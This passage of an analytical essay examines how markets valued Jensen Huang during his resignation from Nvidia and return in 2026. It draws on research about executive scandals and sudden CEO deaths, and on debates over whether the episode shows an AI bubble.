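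Other researchers looked at the misconduct itself, whether or not the executive left. *The Consequences of Managerial Indiscretions* (Walkling, 2017) summarizes a study by Walkling, Brandon Cline and Adam Yore of 219 accusations of dishonesty, substance abuse, sexual misadventure or violence. Companies lost 1.6% of their value on average when such an accusation became public, and 4.1% when it concerned the chief executive. Afterward, companies with an accused chief executive won fewer new major customers and joint venture partners, and became more likely to manipulate earnings or face fraud charges over unrelated matters. These findings help explain why investors might connect an affair with Nvidia's accounts, but they describe a tendency across many companies and aren't evidence about Nvidia's own accounts.

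Most of the accused executives kept their jobs. Cline, Walkling and Yore (2018), in *The Market Price of Managerial Indiscretions*, inferred that their boards thought them worth more than the damage they had done. Nvidia's directors may have reached the same judgment on November 22. They could also have kept Huang because his absence had become too expensive or because the president wanted him back, and the decision alone doesn't show which reason they had.

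### Sudden deaths and founders who left

Researchers often use sudden deaths to estimate what executives are worth, because no board chose the timing and nobody expects the person to return. In *What death can tell*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2014) estimated executives' contributions from the share price's reaction to their deaths, and found that those with higher estimated contributions had also been paid more. The reaction is not always negative. In *Heterogeneous CEO Death Effects*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) concluded that chief executives matter a great deal but that many reduce shareholder value.

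Investors also appear to attach more importance to chief executives than they once did. Craig Crossland of the University of Notre Dame and colleagues studied 240 sudden CEO deaths between 1950 and 2009, and Carrier Management (2016) reported that market reactions, both good and bad, were larger in later decades. In Mendoza College of Business' *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs’ importance*, Crossland suggested that companies could reduce these swings by telling investors more about who would take over.

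Founders have often left without lasting harm to their companies' shares. Phillips (2026), in *Jensen Huang Has Lost $92 Billion*, compared nine well-known companies with the S&P 500 in the year after their founder stepped aside. Four beat the index and five trailed it. Apple did best, finishing 55 percentage points ahead after Steve Jobs left, and Microsoft did worst, finishing 43 points behind after Bill Gates left. After three years, six of the nine were ahead. However, all nine had named a successor, and none of the founders left over a scandal.

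Nvidia's case combined features that mostly appear separately in these groups. Huang was a founder with an outstanding record, he left over personal conduct, no permanent successor was ready, and the scandal involved national security. Any of these might justify a larger reaction, but there is no sample of similar cases to estimate how much larger from. His return makes the one-year and three-year comparisons even less useful, because they track companies that continued without the executive. Jobs at Apple and Sam Altman at OpenAI both returned after being forced out, but Condon found few precedents for a return after a sex scandal.

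### Baker's inference

Baker made this argument in the subtitle of his November 16 newsletter, which he addressed to "logic fans". He did not set out the steps, but the rest of the newsletter suggests the following:

1. If demand for AI chips is real, customers will buy roughly as many whoever runs Nvidia.
2. If Huang is essential to the AI boom, customers will buy far fewer without him.
3. Therefore, if Huang is essential to the boom, demand for AI chips is not real.
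4. A boom without real demand is a bubble.

Real demand here means that customers expect to earn enough from the chips to pay for them without special help from the seller. If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it is about which beliefs are consistent with each other and does not establish that AI is a bubble. Someone who thinks Huang is replaceable can accept every step and still think the boom is sound.

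Baker's argument is most convincing about people who valued Huang for his deals with customers. Kathleen Brooks, an analyst at the broker XTB quoted by Condon, wrote that his return suggested "more of the same when it comes to circular financing" and that the market loved it. Investors who bought Nvidia's shares for that reason were counting on the company to keep helping customers pay for its chips. Nvidia had warned that it might not need all the computing capacity it had committed to buy from other companies. If customers would stop ordering without such commitments, Baker is right that their demand is weaker than Nvidia's sales suggest.

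The argument fails for people who think Huang matters to Nvidia but not to AI as a whole. Suppose customers would spend the same amount on AI chips with or without him. With Huang, Nvidia sells $80 billion worth and keeps 65 cents of each dollar as profit. Without him, it loses $10 billion of those sales to AMD and Broadcom and has to cut prices, so it keeps only 52 cents of each dollar. Its profit falls 30%, from $52 billion to $36.4 billion, even though total demand hasn't changed. Huang's estimated key-person value is also 30% of Nvidia's market capitalization. AMD and Broadcom both rose on the day he resigned, which fits this explanation.

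Baker could reply that he wrote about the boom, not Nvidia, and that other AI shares fell heavily in the second week of Huang's absence and jumped when he returned. These moves are the best market evidence that investors considered Huang essential to more than one company, but they are ambiguous because investors had other reasons to sell that week and US share futures were already rising on November 23 before the news.

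Baker also noted that the hyperscalers seemed to be "going along as if nothing had happened". He thought this was consistent with their becoming less likely to borrow trillions for data centers, which investors might welcome. But it is equally consistent with their wanting the chips regardless of who runs Nvidia. These companies buy more than half of Nvidia's data center products and do not need its money. If their orders held up without Huang, he was not essential to the larger part of the boom.

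Sales also depend on supply, which Nvidia has said limits its growth more than demand does. If Huang could secure more memory and manufacturing capacity than a successor could, customers would receive fewer chips without him even though they wanted just as many. He would then be essential to the pace of the boom even though demand was real. This argument requires Musk to be right about the handshake deals.

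The shares may also have fallen because investors lost trust in Nvidia, rather than because they expected it to sell fewer chips. An investor who doubts that Nvidia has disclosed everything about its chips in China or its accounts will pay less for the shares, even if demand for its chips is strong. The research on indiscretions supports this explanation, as does the size of the fall on the day of the accounting news. But it explains the fall better than the rebound. If Huang's conduct had destroyed investors' trust, bringing him back should not have restored it. Jeremy Roberts of the advisory firm Infotech told Hong that the board was in effect tolerating "an executive leader who misleads them". The rebound suggests either that investors trusted Huang more than they trusted the board without him, or that they cared more about the end of the uncertainty than about trust.

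### Thompson's reply to talk of a burst bubble

On November 17, after Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than a third from their record, the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether Huang had popped the AI bubble. His first answer was no. He cited Furman's comparison of share prices with earnings and the unmet demand for chips. He also noted that Nvidia was trading at less than 13 times its earnings, about the same multiple as the pharmacy chain CVS, while several favorites of the dot-com years had traded at several hundred times theirs.

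This shows that investors were not paying an extreme price for each dollar of Nvidia's profit, but not that the profits will last. A company that sells equipment during an investment boom earns the most just before its customers stop buying, so its price-earnings ratio can be lowest when the risk to investors is greatest.

Thompson also quoted Paul Kedrosky, whose work he relies on for predictions of an AI bubble, as saying that Huang's exit would change Nvidia's prospects less than people thought. Chips take so long to design, test and build that Nvidia already had years of products in progress. Kedrosky's view is notable because someone who expects a bubble to burst might have treated the resignation as the trigger. It also conflicts with the high estimates of Huang's value. If Huang's absence would hardly matter for several years, almost all of the $49 a share has to come from profits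 in the 2030s, which investors normally discount heavily, or from something other than his work on products.

Thompson made the case against a burst bubble, then wrote that the opposite case was not hard to make either. He listed four pressures: Huang's resignation, higher borrowing costs, signs of slower revenue growth at the leading AI developers, and the election of politicians hostile to AI. He thought the danger was that they could make one another worse. On this account, Huang's departure could contribute to a crash without being its main cause, and his return removed only one of the four.

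### Whether the relief was a bad sign

C.J. Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, greeted Huang's reinstatement with "All is right in the world again". Cantor helps to finance Nvidia's customers, so it had its own interest in his return.

According to Tangermann, David Morrison of Trade Nation thought that depending on one man who had admitted to an affair with a suspected spy "reeks of desperation". Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026) quotes Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, as saying the episode suggested that Huang was "too big to be fired". The phrase echoes "too big to fail", a term for banks that governments rescue because their collapse would hurt everyone else. A board that cannot remove its chief executive has lost its main way to control him, so shareholders may have gained $40 a share but also taken on a new risk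 that day.

The size of the rally is evidence of shaky confidence, though not of an inflated price. A small change in expected growth can move very expensive shares a long way, but Nvidia's were cheap. By the valuation formula used earlier, a rise from 8.4 to 11 times expected earnings means that the gap between the return investors demanded and the growth they expected narrowed by almost three percentage points. A 31% rise in AMD's shares, starting from 29 times earnings, would have required a change of only about 0.8 points. Either investors greatly changed their view of Nvidia's long-term future over one weekend, or many of them were trading on fear on Friday and relief on Monday.

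James St. Aubin, chief investment officer at Ocean Park Asset Management, doubted that the rally would reverse the wider decline, because Huang's return did not resolve investors' questions about what AI spending would earn. Consistent with his view, the shares had lost about two-thirds of their November 23 gain by December 4, although Huang was still chief executive. If the whole gain had reflected the value of having him in charge, the shares should have kept it while he stayed, apart from the effect of other news.
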